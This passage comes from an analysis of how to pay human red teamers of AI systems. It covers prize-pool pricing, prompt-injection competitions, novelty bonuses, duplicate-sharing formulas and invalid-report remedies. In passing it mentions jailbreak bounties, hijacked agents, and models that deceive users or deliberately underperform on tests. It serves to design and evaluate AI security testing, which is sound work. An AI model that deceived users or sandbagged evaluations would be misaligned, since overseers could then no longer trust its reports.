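### Why the price per success does not measure safety

Dividing the prize pool by those totals gives

$171,800 / 62,000 ≈ $2.80 per success, and

$171,800 / 2,000 ≈ $86 per participant.

The $2.80 per successful attack depends on the size of the pool, which the organisers fixed before the competition began, so it is not the price of breaking an AI agent. If the sponsors had doubled the pool and the same people had made the same attacks, each success would have cost $5.50 and the models would have looked twice as safe by this measure.

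The choice of scenarios also affects the price. Attacks through planted data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and attacks through the chat in 5.7%, so a competition with more planted data would probably have produced cheaper successes against the same models. The $2.80 figure also excludes the cost of running the models and any time that participants spent without winning anything. It is an average over 22 models and 44 behaviours, but a company that uses one of those models needs to know how much effort it takes to find that model's worst failure. The average doesn't show whether a severe failure costs nothing to find or $50,000. In this competition, every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour.

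The average of $86 per participant depends on how many people the prizes attracted, and it is a poor guide to what people earned. Participants received money only if they had won at least $100 in total. Smaller sums carried over to future competitions, so someone who won exactly $86 would have received nothing at the time.

Competitions can still be informative. NIST, the US standards agency, describes them as "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are" under attack. That is fair for comparisons within one competition, where the models face the same participants and rules, although a model's entry date can still skew the results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already practiced for weeks.

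A better measure of difficulty would be the time a skilled person needs to break a particular model in a particular way. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, gave rough figures for this to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. He said that in the company's first competition, in September 2024, red teamers often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever red teamers could usually break them within about a day. To collect such figures, an organiser only needs to add a timestamp when each person starts work on each target.

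### The later prompt injection competitions

The 2026 competition held by Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models, and every scenario used planted data. It awarded $40,000 in prizes for 8,648 successes, or $4.63 per success, two-thirds more than in 2025. This time attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, so the higher cost doesn't show that agents had become safer. The average again covers very different models, with attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeding 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

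The prize money came to $86 for each of the 464 participants, the same as in 2025, although the models, the scenarios and the size of the pool had all changed. With only two competitions to compare, this could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the size of the pool largely determines how many people take part. For ordinary computer security bounties, Rethink Priorities estimated roughly one participant per $50.

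Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so participants weren't running out of ways to succeed, and a bigger prize pool would probably have produced more successes. A small number of skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. If five of them leave for a better-paid contest, the success rate may fall even though the system hasn't changed.

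Gray Swan has turned the competition into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August 2026. In October 2026 the company opened IPI Black, a three-week challenge with $300,000 in prizes, its largest pool yet according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection paid for the prizes, and new scenarios appeared every week. A human participant has to direct each agent under test, and participants who ignore an agent that starts misbehaving face a ban from this and future competitions.

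Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's online community of about 15,000 hasn't shrunk, but he said that keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work. Besides money, the company offers beginners' challenges, training certificates, and invitations for top performers to join paid tests for clients. Open contests can also find people no employer would have thought to hire, such as the lawyer from Melbourne who was the best performer on the original platform.

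### Large prizes for rare failures

Developers who want one serious failure rather than thousands of small ones offer more money for fewer findings. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, for previously unreported vulnerabilities in its two new open-weight models. It was interested in subtle problems, such as deceiving users or deliberately doing badly on tests. Entrants had to present their findings to a judging panel.

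Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. She pointed out that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known, or whether anyone had dealt with them. She also wanted OpenAI to explain how findings would lead to changes. The uncertainty about known vulnerabilities directly affects pay, because entrants who can't see the list of known failures can't tell whether months of work will qualify, and they have to trust the panel not to reject an awkward finding as already known.

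An earlier OpenAI contest suggests what can go wrong when a panel chooses winners by broad criteria. In 2022 the company asked the public for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic outputs, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its models. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher felt that none of the entries taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, mainly because the contest was badly designed. In future, the researcher would ask for a set of examples of the same weakness, which is harder to produce than one lucky output. Rethink Priorities favours having an independent body define dangerous behaviour in advance and pay up to $1 million for proof of it.

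Standing bounties have no fixed end date, and most have narrower criteria. Some pay for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions.

| Programme | Top reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions |
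| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge |
| Anthropic | $35,000 | A new jailbreak method that gets answers to a set of harmful biological questions |
| Google | $20,000 | Harmful actions by its AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of a model's parameters |

OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and the $7,500 limit comes from Quinn's coverage of the launch. The biology terms come from OpenAI (2026), which doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and made the temporary programme permanent. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the terms at Anthropic and Google. Both biology programmes accept only selected applicants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Google's bounty and OpenAI's safety bounty don't pay for ordinary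 jailbreaks, such as getting a chatbot to be rude.

That exclusion keeps out easy breaks, but other terms may rule out important findings. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time. The forum post objects that the right vulnerability could do substantial damage even if it worked only once. Such a threshold also creates a risk that red teamers won't be paid for attacks that meet it. If validators tried an attack ten times, one that works half the time would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of such tests.

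The same post reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that its average payment over three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks this is most likely because the systems were already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why.

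With an all-or-nothing prize, red teamers also have reason to keep partial results to themselves. Someone who can get a model to answer four out of five dangerous questions has found something important but hasn't won, and the developer might fix the weakness if they report it, ending their chance of winning. OpenAI says it may pay smaller sums for partial success, at its discretion. A published scale of partial payments would work better, because red teamers can't count on discretionary ones when deciding whether to report.

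If many capable people know about a $50,000 prize, have enough time and still don't win it, finding the failure probably takes more effort than $50,000 is worth to them. An organiser can't learn this from a price of $2.80. The conclusion is weak when the developer admits few applicants, or when nobody outside knows how many tried. A 1% chance of $50,000 is worth $500 on average, the same as one typical finding in the invented programme, but 99 people in 100 would earn nothing. If the prize attracts more entrants, it also has to grow to keep each entrant's expected reward the same.

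In the invented programme, a $50,000 prize would leave $35,000 for ordinary findings, enough for 70 instead of 170. It is safer to announce the prize on the first day than in the last week. By the last week the easy failures would already be known, but red teamers who expected a late prize would hold back their severe findings for three weeks. If nobody wins the prize, the organiser still has the $50,000.

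## Spreading red teamers across different kinds of failure

Red teamers who are paid for each valid finding will all search where they are most likely to succeed. Suppose ten people test a system that has two undiscovered failures, A and B. In one week, each person who looks for A has a 50% chance of finding it, and each person who looks for B has a 20% chance. If the organiser pays $500 for every valid report, including duplicates, a week spent on A earns $250 on average and a week spent on B earns $100, so all ten look for A. They almost certainly find it, but the organiser pays for it about five times and nobody finds B.

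The organiser would do much better with four people on A and six on B, which gives a 94% chance of finding A and a 74% chance of finding B. But nobody will move to B on their own, because moving costs $150 a week.

Paying only once for each failure solves part of the problem. If the $500 goes to the first finder, or if all finders share it equally, ten people looking for A can expect only $50 each, so some will switch to B. They stop switching when six are on A, expecting $82 each, and four are on B, expecting $74 each. That is still too many on A. The sixth person there raises the chance of finding A by less than two percentage points, while a fifth person on B would raise the chance of finding B by eight. The sixth person stays on A because most of the money they expect to earn would otherwise have gone to the other five.

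An organiser who wants red teamers to search more widely can pay extra for new kinds of failure, cut the pay for duplicates more steeply, or partly decide who searches where and when.

### Two experiments with novelty pay

Rehse and colleagues tested novelty pay in two preregistered experiments, in April and July 2025. They recruited 521 people for the first and 554 for the second through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to get harassing replies out of a chatbot. After passing a comprehension check, participants held three free-form conversations. The median participant took just over half an hour.

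The chatbot ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model from 2023. An OpenAI moderation tool gave each reply a harassment score *h* between 0 and 1. A second OpenAI model turned the reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The novelty score *n* was the distance from the new reply's embedding to the nearest earlier one, rescaled to a fixed range. For example, if all the earlier replies were about politics, a reply about sports would score high.

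The control group saw only the harassment score. The novelty group saw both scores after every reply, so its members could change course during the conversation. On top of a fixed fee, the bonuses were as follows, with *B* as the maximum bonus in the control group:

| Group | Bonus | Range of *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Control, both experiments | *B* × *h* | Not used |
| Novelty, first experiment | *B* × *h* × *n* | 0 to 1 |
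| Novelty, second experiment | *B* × *h* × *n* | 1 to 2 |

For the same reply, the novelty group could earn no more than the control group in the first experiment and no less in the second. Without the second experiment, low pay alone could have explained a poor result for the novelty group.

The researchers measured novelty-weighted harm by multiplying harassment by novelty for every reply, taking the best reply from each conversation and averaging these for each participant. The novelty group scored lower in both experiments (*p* = 0.025 and *p* = 0.037), contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. Those values come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, and two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07. Neither result is strong by itself, but they agree, and higher pay in the second experiment didn't help.

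The novelty group lost because it was significantly worse at eliciting harassment, while its best replies were not significantly more novel. Many participants already struggled to get one harassing reply, and a second goal made the task harder. Paying for novelty did change what people tried. Their messages were slightly but significantly more varied than the control group's. The chatbot's replies were not consistently more varied, though they differed in content on average. Rehse and colleagues suggest that participants may have shared the same ideas about what would count as novel, in which case their attempts to be original would have led to similar replies.

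### Why the efficiency gain is mostly arithmetic

In the first experiment, the novelty group also seemed to offer better value, delivering more novelty-weighted harm per euro of bonus. In the second experiment, it delivered less. Rehse and colleagues attribute this partly to the payment scheme, but the scheme could explain all of it.

A reply with a harassment score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.4 on the first scale has a novelty-weighted harm of 0.24. It earns the control group 0.6 of the maximum bonus and the novelty group 0.24. If both groups had produced only replies like this one, the novelty group would have looked two and a half times as efficient without searching any differently. On the second scale, the same reply has a novelty score of 1.4, so the novelty group earns 0.84 of the maximum bonus and looks 40% more expensive than the control group. The efficiency results therefore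 can't show whether novelty pay improves the search.

They do show that an organiser can sometimes pay less without getting less effort, since the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many messages they sent. A smaller bonus for harassment alone might have saved just as much.

When the researchers looked only at replies above a minimum harassment score, the novelty group's replies were significantly more novel at every threshold they tried, in both experiments. At some thresholds, the group's novelty-weighted harm was also higher. This suggests paying for novelty only when a finding is harmful enough, but the experiments didn't test that rule, because participants could still earn a bonus for weakly harassing replies, which the researchers removed afterwards. People who know that weak replies earn nothing might search differently.

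It is also unclear how much of this carries over to a serious exercise. The participants were ordinary panel members with half an hour, and skilled red teamers with four weeks might well manage two goals at once. The study also covered just one old model and one kind of harm, and programs did all the scoring. The paper is an unfinished draft with several tables missing, and it gives the number of participants as "over 200" in one place and more than a thousand in another.

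### Different words or a different failure

Another weakness of novelty scores based on embeddings is that they mostly measure the subject of a text. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated attacks with 50 harmful goals and measured how similar their embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. Two attacks that shared both goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, but changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. A red teamer can therefore raise their novelty score more by repeating an old trick on a new subject than by changing the trick. Whether the repeated trick is worth paying for depends on the exercise. A shop may want to know that the same trick gets both refunds and customers' addresses out of its assistant, but one repair might fix both.

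Red teamers can also raise the score with padding. A harassing reply followed by three paragraphs about gardening scores as very different from earlier harassing replies. Automated attackers have learned similar tricks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that was rewarded for varied text and earned those rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text, while its underlying strategy stayed the same.

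The score also falls as an exercise goes on, because the more reports there are, the more likely a new one is to be close to an earlier one. *DiveR-CT* (2025), a study of automated red teaming, found that rewards for distance from past attacks stagnate as those attacks accumulate. In a four-week programme, the same finding would probably earn less in the last week than in the first. That gives people a reason to report early, but it's unfair to those who join late or spend three weeks on something difficult.

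He and colleagues tried to measure strategies instead of wording. In their method, a language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program condenses the descriptions into a short list of known strategies. Another language model then rates how completely the known strategies explain each new attack, and the attacker's bonus for novelty is

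*success* × (1 − *share explained*),

where *success* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. The program rebuilds the list at intervals and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier strategy.

This method found a much wider range of strategies, as measured by how well the collected strategies explained a separate set of attacks. It scored about 0.60 against one target model and 0.77 against another, while RL-Hammer, an earlier method, levelled off at about 0.20 and 0.35. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because this measure closely resembles the reward used to train it.

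The same study trained target models to resist the attacks that two earlier methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, had found. On one target, PISmith had broken 69% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer only 33%. Yet after training on PISmith's attacks, that target still failed up to 47.5% of the time against new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's larger collection also gave weaker protection in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two tasks out of 40. The one large gap shows that a developer can receive more successful attacks and end up with a less secure system.

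### Paying for novelty only when an attack works

Song and colleagues tested the threshold rule on an automated attacker. The attacker earned one bonus for using neglected strategies and another for varying its content, but only for attacks that scored above a minimum level of effectiveness. When they removed the minimum in a small test on 30 harmful goals, the diversity score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but first-try success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. The same trade-off between variety and effectiveness hurt the human participants.

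With the minimum in place, the attacker gained variety with little loss of success. For the same number of successful attacks on three leading models, it used between 1.6 and 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as the strongest comparison method. It was also the most successful method in most of the tests, although that comparison method did better against one model on one set of goals. In the small test, removing either bonus for variety lowered first-try success. Some reward for variety therefore seems to help an attacker, but when the researchers roughly doubled the weight of the bonuses, the share of goals reached within five tries fell from 93% to 73%.

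In successful attacks, the most common strategies also differed from model to model, and the top ten made up only about half of the strategies used against each one. An organiser who knows only the most popular attacks on one system would miss many of the failures in another.

Diversity rewards are not reliable yet. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding one sometimes produced a better and more varied attacker, but it also made training unstable, and some runs ended with very poor attackers. An organiser can discard a failed training run and start again, but it's harder to restart a human red-teaming exercise after 200 people have spent a week working under a confusing pay rule.

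For human red teamers, the simplest threshold is the success criterion itself. The organiser in the invented programme could pay $350 for any valid finding and up to $300 more for novelty. If novelty scores averaged 0.5, findings would still cost $500 on average. A report that failed the criterion would earn nothing, however original it was. Validators could assign the novelty score by asking whether any known failure explains the new one. This test is harder to fool than a measure of distance between texts, but it takes longer than a $15 check. The bonus would also change where people look, making the findings less suitable for estimating how many failures remain.

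A near-copy would still earn $350 under this rule, so the organiser needs a separate rule for duplicates.

### Splitting the reward for duplicates

Audit contests have the most experience with such rules. In these contests, anyone can search a piece of blockchain software for flaws and win a share of a prize pool. On Code4rena, one of the main platforms, several people often report the same flaw. According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, a page of its documentation, each of *n* finders receives

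*w* × 0.85^(*n* − 1) / *n*

shares of the pool, where *w* is 10 for a high-risk flaw and 3 for a medium-risk one. Dividing by *n* splits the reward, and the factor 0.85 shrinks the total with each further report. The submission that the judges select for the final report gets 30% more.

The formula pays far more for flaws that few people find. In one of Code4rena's examples, a high-risk flaw that only one person found earned about $4,800. Another high-risk flaw had 19 reports, and none earned more than about $22. A further 10% of the pool for high- and medium-risk flaws goes to the person or team with the most unique findings.

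Code4rena originally used 0.9 instead of 0.85, and other platforms copied that figure. Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work* gives the 0.9 version for its contests. In Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, a high-risk flaw worth 10 points to a sole finder is worth 4.5 points each to two finders and 2.7 each to three, which matches the 0.9 formula. The discount is meant both to spread participants across different flaws and to stop them from reporting one flaw through several accounts. HackenProof, another platform, calls the 0.9 formula "Sybil-resistant".

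The 0.9 formula penalizes a red teamer for reporting a flaw through a second account only if nobody else has found that flaw. With *w* set to 1, a sole finder who does this turns one share of 1 into two shares of 0.45, and so loses 10%. But if one rival has found the same flaw, the second account raises the number of reports from two to three, and each report's share falls from 0.45 to 0.27. The cheat owns two of the three, for a total of 0.54, and gains 20%, while the honest rival loses 40%.

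Drastic Watermelon (2025), an auditor writing under a pen name, works through many such cases in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, published on the blog of the audit firm yAudit. Under the 0.9 formula, anyone who submits two to six copies gains as long as at least one other person has found the flaw. The lower factor of 0.85 nearly halves the largest possible gain but doesn't remove it.

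The table compares the rules for one person who adds a second account. It leaves out Code4rena's 30% bonus, and the first row assumes that both finders are equally fast.

| Rule | Sole finder, one account → two | One honest rival, one account → two |
|---|---|---|
| First finder takes everything | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Factor of 0.9 | 1 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.54 |
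| Factor of 0.85 | 1 → 0.85 | 0.43 → 0.48 |
| Factor of 0.5 | 1 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.17 |

More generally, if the factor is *d* and there are already *n* reports, including the cheat's own, a second account pays when

2*d*^*n* / (*n* + 1) > *d*^(*n* − 1) / *n*, which simplifies to *n*(2*d* − 1) > 1.

This holds once *n* reaches 2 if *d* is 0.9 or 0.85, but it never holds if *d* is 0.5 or lower, no matter how many accounts are added. Such a steep discount, however, penalizes honest people for bad luck. If two people independently found the same $500 failure, each would get $125 instead of $250.

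Cheats don't know how many rivals they have, which protects the milder formulas in practice. Suppose there is either one rival or none. Under the 0.9 formula, a second account raises a cheat's average score only if the chance of a rival is above 53%, and under the 0.85 formula only if it is above 73%. Drastic Watermelon points out that live judging removes this protection. A participant who submits once and then learns that the report is a duplicate can add more copies with no risk of being the sole finder. Someone with one of three reports of a high-risk flaw has 2.7 points under the 0.9 formula, and two more copies would raise that to about 3.9. The organiser should therefore wait until submissions close before telling anyone whether a report was a duplicate.

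A cheat also needs a convincing second identity. Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treat repeated submissions from the same person or team as one, so rewording a report isn't enough. Identity documents and tax forms are much harder to duplicate than email addresses. Reports by the same writer also tend to sound alike, though language models have probably made that easier to hide.

In the example with failures A and B, equal sharing left six people on A and four on B. A factor of 0.9 would give the same result, but 0.85 would move one person from A to B, leaving five on each. That is closer to the ideal of four on A and six on B, so a steeper discount can improve the search as well as discourage cloning.

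In audit contests, judges can usually trace a flaw to a particular place in the code. Code4rena counts all submissions that identify the same functional vulnerability as duplicates, even if they describe different ways to exploit it. With a language model, nobody may know the cause, so validators have to decide how similar two failures must be to count as one. If they merge failures too readily, red teamers lose money on findings that were really different, but if they require too close a match, red teamers can sell the same failure several times. The organiser should write down the rule, with examples, before the first report arrives.

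### Paying only the first finder

Paying only the first finder makes cloning pointless, because a second account can't be first again. It also makes the organiser's bill easy to predict. But it makes red teamers race. Someone who needs three days to document a severe failure properly may lose the reward to a person who sent in two careless lines on the first day. People may also avoid hard problems if they expect somebody else to get there first.

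Red teamers have no reason to report a failure if they know someone else has probably reported it already. The organiser then sees less of the overlap between searches, which capture-recapture needs. A small payment for later reports would keep them coming, but it would also reward people who report the same failure again from second accounts. If duplicates earned $50 each, someone with ten extra accounts could make $500 by resubmitting one failure from each, as much as a typical finding earns.

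Some bug bounty platforms go further and penalise duplicates. HackerOne lowers the reputation score of people who submit them, and this can affect which programmes they may join later. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bug bounties in which only the first reporter gets paid, shows that such penalties can leave the organiser worse off, because people spend time checking their reports that they could have spent searching for flaws. The harm is greatest when the organiser depends on outsiders to find flaws and can sort duplicates with little effort. Penalties are even harder to justify in AI testing if the organiser keeps earlier reports secret, because red teamers then can't check for duplicates and are punished only for bad luck.

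### A prize that rivals can take over

In most contests, people lose interest in a problem once someone has solved it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a competition designed to prevent this. More than 500 people attacked AI agents in a series of challenges. Each challenge had a $200 prize for the shortest prompt that worked, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize from the current holder. A successful prompt also earned 5,000 points, minus one for each token (a short piece of text that language models process). The seven highest scorers shared another $14,600.

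Each challenge had its own $200 prize, so people with no hope of the $8,000 first prize still had a reason to try the less crowded challenges. Only one prompt could hold each $200 prize, so second accounts were no use for winning it. But the rule rewards short prompts, and shortening a known attack may reveal nothing about other failures. It could even keep people refining one attack when they should be looking for another.

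The rule also gives people a reason to wait. If a prompt that is shorter by a single token takes the whole $200, the safest time to submit it is just before the deadline, when nobody can respond. An organiser could require an improvement of at least 10%, or pay the prize by the day. Over four weeks, that would be about $7 for each day someone has the shortest prompt, so a person who waited until the last day would get only $7.

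To spread people over different failures, an organiser could offer one such prize for each kind of failure and give it to whoever holds the most serious valid finding. With 20 kinds and $500 for each, this would cost $10,000 of the invented programme's budget. Nasr and colleagues didn't compare their prize with any other scheme, so it's unclear how it affected the search or whether this version would work.

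Their competition shows how much a group can add to its best member. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that people and an automated attacker both attempted. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them, and the automated attacker in 69%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the automated attacker ran only once. But the group result matters more than the individual one to an organiser who wants to find as many failures as possible.

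### Waves and lists of known failures

An organiser can also spread red teamers out by releasing scenarios in stages. Gray Swan's 2025 competition released its 44 scenarios in weekly waves, so each group was the newest target for a time. If all 44 had appeared on the first day, most people would probably have started with those that looked easiest. Nobody seems to have tested whether waves widen the search, and they leave people less time to work on the scenarios released last.

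Changing the pay from week to week is riskier. A rising rate gives people a reason to hold findings back, as OpenAI's limited campaigns do. Ignoring shared rewards, a 50% increase in the second week would make waiting worthwhile whenever the flaw had more than a two-thirds chance of still being eligible. A falling rate rewards early reports. A security contest for the Ethereum blockchain multiplied the reward for valid reports by 2 in its first week and by 1.5 in its second. It also discouraged waiting because its developers repaired each flaw as soon as someone reported it, and duplicates stopped counting once the repair was public. AI developers could repair flaws as soon as testers report them, but the system would then change during the test, and success rates from different weeks would no longer be comparable.

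Code4rena used to combine a wave with a list of known flaws. Its *Historical info* describes a "bot race" in the first hour of each audit, in which automated tools competed to produce the best report. Code4rena shared the winning report with all participants within 24 hours and did not pay them for reporting anything in it. It paid for the best tool instead of paying 100 people for the same obvious flaw, and left the harder flaws to people. Code4rena has since dropped the race, but the idea still suits AI testing, where automated attackers can find the easy failures cheaply before the human red teamers start.

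Red teamers can see from a published list where nobody has looked yet. They can't learn this from a novelty score, which only measures how unusual their last attempt was. After their experiments, Rehse and colleagues similarly concluded that red teamers might need explicit guidance on neglected areas.

A detailed list also gives working attacks to everyone who reads it, and some readers will submit slight variations. If it shows how many people reported each failure, cheats can work out exactly when a second account would be profitable. The organiser can avoid most of these problems by describing what went wrong without the input that caused it, for example "the assistant paid out $80 without approval", and by giving numbers only for broad areas. A weekly table of the hours spent and the number of valid findings in each area would show people where the gaps are without revealing any attack.

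### Assigning areas

The most direct solution is to tell red teamers where to search. Automated red teaming offers a model. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an attacker that works through a fixed catalogue of techniques, so its coverage is easy to measure. An earlier system, Rainbow Teaming, tried to find an attack for every combination of risk category and attack style. By contrast, the red teaming of Google's Gemini 4 rewarded novel techniques, but *AutoPI* notes that Google published neither a list of strategies nor any coverage figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how broad its coverage was.

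Assigning red teamers to specific kinds of failure makes it informative when they find nothing. If red teamers choose freely and report no privacy failures, the system may be good at protecting privacy, or nobody may have tested it. If five people were assigned to privacy and found nothing after a known number of hours, the organiser has some evidence of how hard such failures are to find.

A catalogue contains only the kinds of failure that its writers thought of, so people who stick to it won't find the others. An assigned area also may not suit the skills of the person who gets it. Pay has to match the assignment too, because a flat rate underpays people in hard areas. If a finding takes three times as long as usual, the organiser would have to offer $1,500 instead of $500, or pay people for their time instead.

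The invented programme could combine assigned and free search. In the first two weeks, 100 of the 200 red teamers would work in 20 assigned areas, five to each area, and each person would receive a guaranteed $100 for documented work. That would cost $10,000 and leave $75,000 for 150 findings at $500 each. The other 100 would search wherever they liked from the start, so the whole exercise wouldn't be limited to the catalogue.

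If each person had 17 hours over the four weeks, an assigned area would get about 42 hours of work in the first two weeks. At 20 hours per finding, an area of average difficulty would still produce no findings about 12% of the time by chance, or in two or three of the 20 areas. The organiser shouldn't call those areas safe. After the second week, it could publish the table of hours and findings, let everyone choose areas freely, and raise the price in areas that still had no findings. As with any later increase in pay, it would have to announce on the first day that the price might rise, and apply the higher price to earlier findings too.

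## Discouraging invalid reports

A red teamer who earns $500 for a valid finding and nothing for an invalid one has no reason to hold back a doubtful report. A report with a 5% chance of being valid earns $25 on average and costs nothing to send. But the organiser has to pay for checking the invalid reports too. If each check costs $15, the organiser spends $300 on checking per valid finding when 5% of reports are valid, and $100 when 15% are.

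An organiser can benefit from checking some guesses, even if most are wrong. Suppose it pays $500 for each valid finding, and checking a report costs $15. If a finding is worth $2,000 to the organiser, it gains $1,500 from each valid report, so a report needs only a 1% chance of being valid to justify the check. If a finding is worth $600, the gain is $100 and the report needs a 15% chance. Red teamers still benefit from sending reports below either threshold, because even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being valid earns them 50 cents on average.

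Most of the evidence on invalid reports comes from security bug bounties, where low-quality reports were common long before language models could write them. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* cites programmes at GitHub, Facebook and Google where only 4%, 5% and 7% of reports were useful. There is less data on AI systems. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) counts just over 140 reports about Google's generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led to a fix, a similar rate to Google's other bounties.

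### Why red teamers don't check before submitting

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents an economic model of this problem. The hackers in the model correspond to red teamers, and the organisation corresponds to the organiser.

Red teamers first spend time *t* searching and find *D*(*t*) potential failures. Each further hour turns up fewer than the last. A share *φ* of the potential failures are real, but nobody can tell which ones without checking. They then spend time *v* checking, which settles *I*(*v*) of the cases. They discard those that turn out to be wrong and submit the rest, including any they haven't checked.

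Suppose a red teamer has 100 potential failures, 20 of them real, and checks 50. If those 50 are typical, the red teamer confirms 10, discards 40, and submits the 10 along with the 50 unchecked ones. The organiser receives 60 reports, 20 of them valid. Without any checking, it would have received 100 reports, also with 20 valid. In general, the organiser receives *φD*(*t*) valid reports and (1 − *φ*)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*)) invalid ones.

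If the bounty is *b* and an hour of the red teamers' time is worth *W* to them, they gain

*bφD*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*).

If a valid report is worth *V* to the organiser and processing any report costs *C*, the organiser gains

(*V* − *b*)*φD*(*t*) − *C*[*φD*(*t*) + (1 − *φ*)(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*))].

In the red teamers' formula, *v* appears only as a cost, −*Wv*, so whatever *t* is, they do best with *v* = 0 and nobody checks. The organiser would like *v* to be higher, because it saves *C* on every invalid case that a red teamer discards, but the red teamers get none of that saving.

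With *v* at zero, red teamers search until another hour earns no more than it costs them. That happens when

*bφD*′(*t*) = *W*,

where *D*′(*t*) is the rate at which further searching turns up potential failures. This rate keeps falling, so there is at most one such point, and if even the start of the search doesn't pay, they stay away. A higher bounty makes people search for longer, but it doesn't make them check. If a fifth of potential failures are real, the organiser gets four invalid reports with every valid one, however much it pays.

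### Three remedies in the model

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only people whose reports are valid often enough. A rate limit caps how many reports a person can send in a given period. The third, their own proposal, is called a "validation reward", though in the version they analysed the organiser deducts a fixed sum from a red teamer's earnings for each invalid report. They also mention the reverse, a lower bounty with a bonus for accuracy.

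For a numerical test, the researchers assumed that a fifth of potential failures are real and that a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report. In the first version, all the red teamers were equally good at checking, and the bounty stayed at 2.07 times the processing cost, the organiser's best choice without any remedy. In the second version, they added a group who checked much more slowly and let the organiser pick the best bounty for each remedy. The paper doesn't list the valid reports lost under each remedy, but they can be calculated from its formulas.

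| Remedy | Best setting with one group | Valid reports lost | Organiser's gain, one group | Organiser's gain, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 74% of reports valid | 24% | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 0.2 reports per period, in the model's units | 34% | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction per invalid report | About 8% of the bounty or more | 29% | 69% | 52% |

All three remedies reduce the number of valid reports because checking takes time and people search less when each report requires more work. Red teamers have to check 91% of what they find to raise their accuracy from 20% to 74%.

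The rate limit is also the easiest to get wrong. The organiser's gain falls quickly when the limit is looser or stricter than the best setting, and too strict a limit can leave the organiser worse off than having none. Each of the other two remedies works almost equally well over a wide range of settings, unless the bounty is so low that people give up.

With one group of fast checkers and one of slow checkers, the deduction does best because people can decide how much checking is worthwhile. By the paper's formula, fast checkers start to check once the deduction exceeds 3% of the bounty in the first version. (The text gives a figure about ten times higher, but this is apparently a misprint, since the graph agrees with the formula.) Slow checkers start only at about 24%. Below that, they accept the deduction and keep searching, which may be the best use of their time. An accuracy threshold,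 by contrast, requires the same accuracy from both groups.

The gains would be smaller in the invented programme, because its checks are cheap. Each costs $15, only 3% of the $500 bounty, whereas processing a report in the model costs almost half as much as the bounty. If red teamers behaved as in the model, the accuracy threshold would spare the organiser about 15 invalid reports for each valid one lost, which saves about $230. The deduction would spare it 14 and the rate limit 12. With the threshold, the organiser would also save the $500 bounty and the $15 check on the lost valid report, for a total of about $745. An organiser who values a finding at more than that would do better to check everything, provided that the validators have time.

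Laszka and colleagues also assume that red teamers judge their own discoveries correctly and never invent any, and that the organiser never rejects a valid report. With AI systems, even honest people can disagree about whether a failure is real. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models platforms' anti-spam measures but leaves out low-quality reports, so it can't show how well the measures deter them.

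### Accuracy records on real platforms

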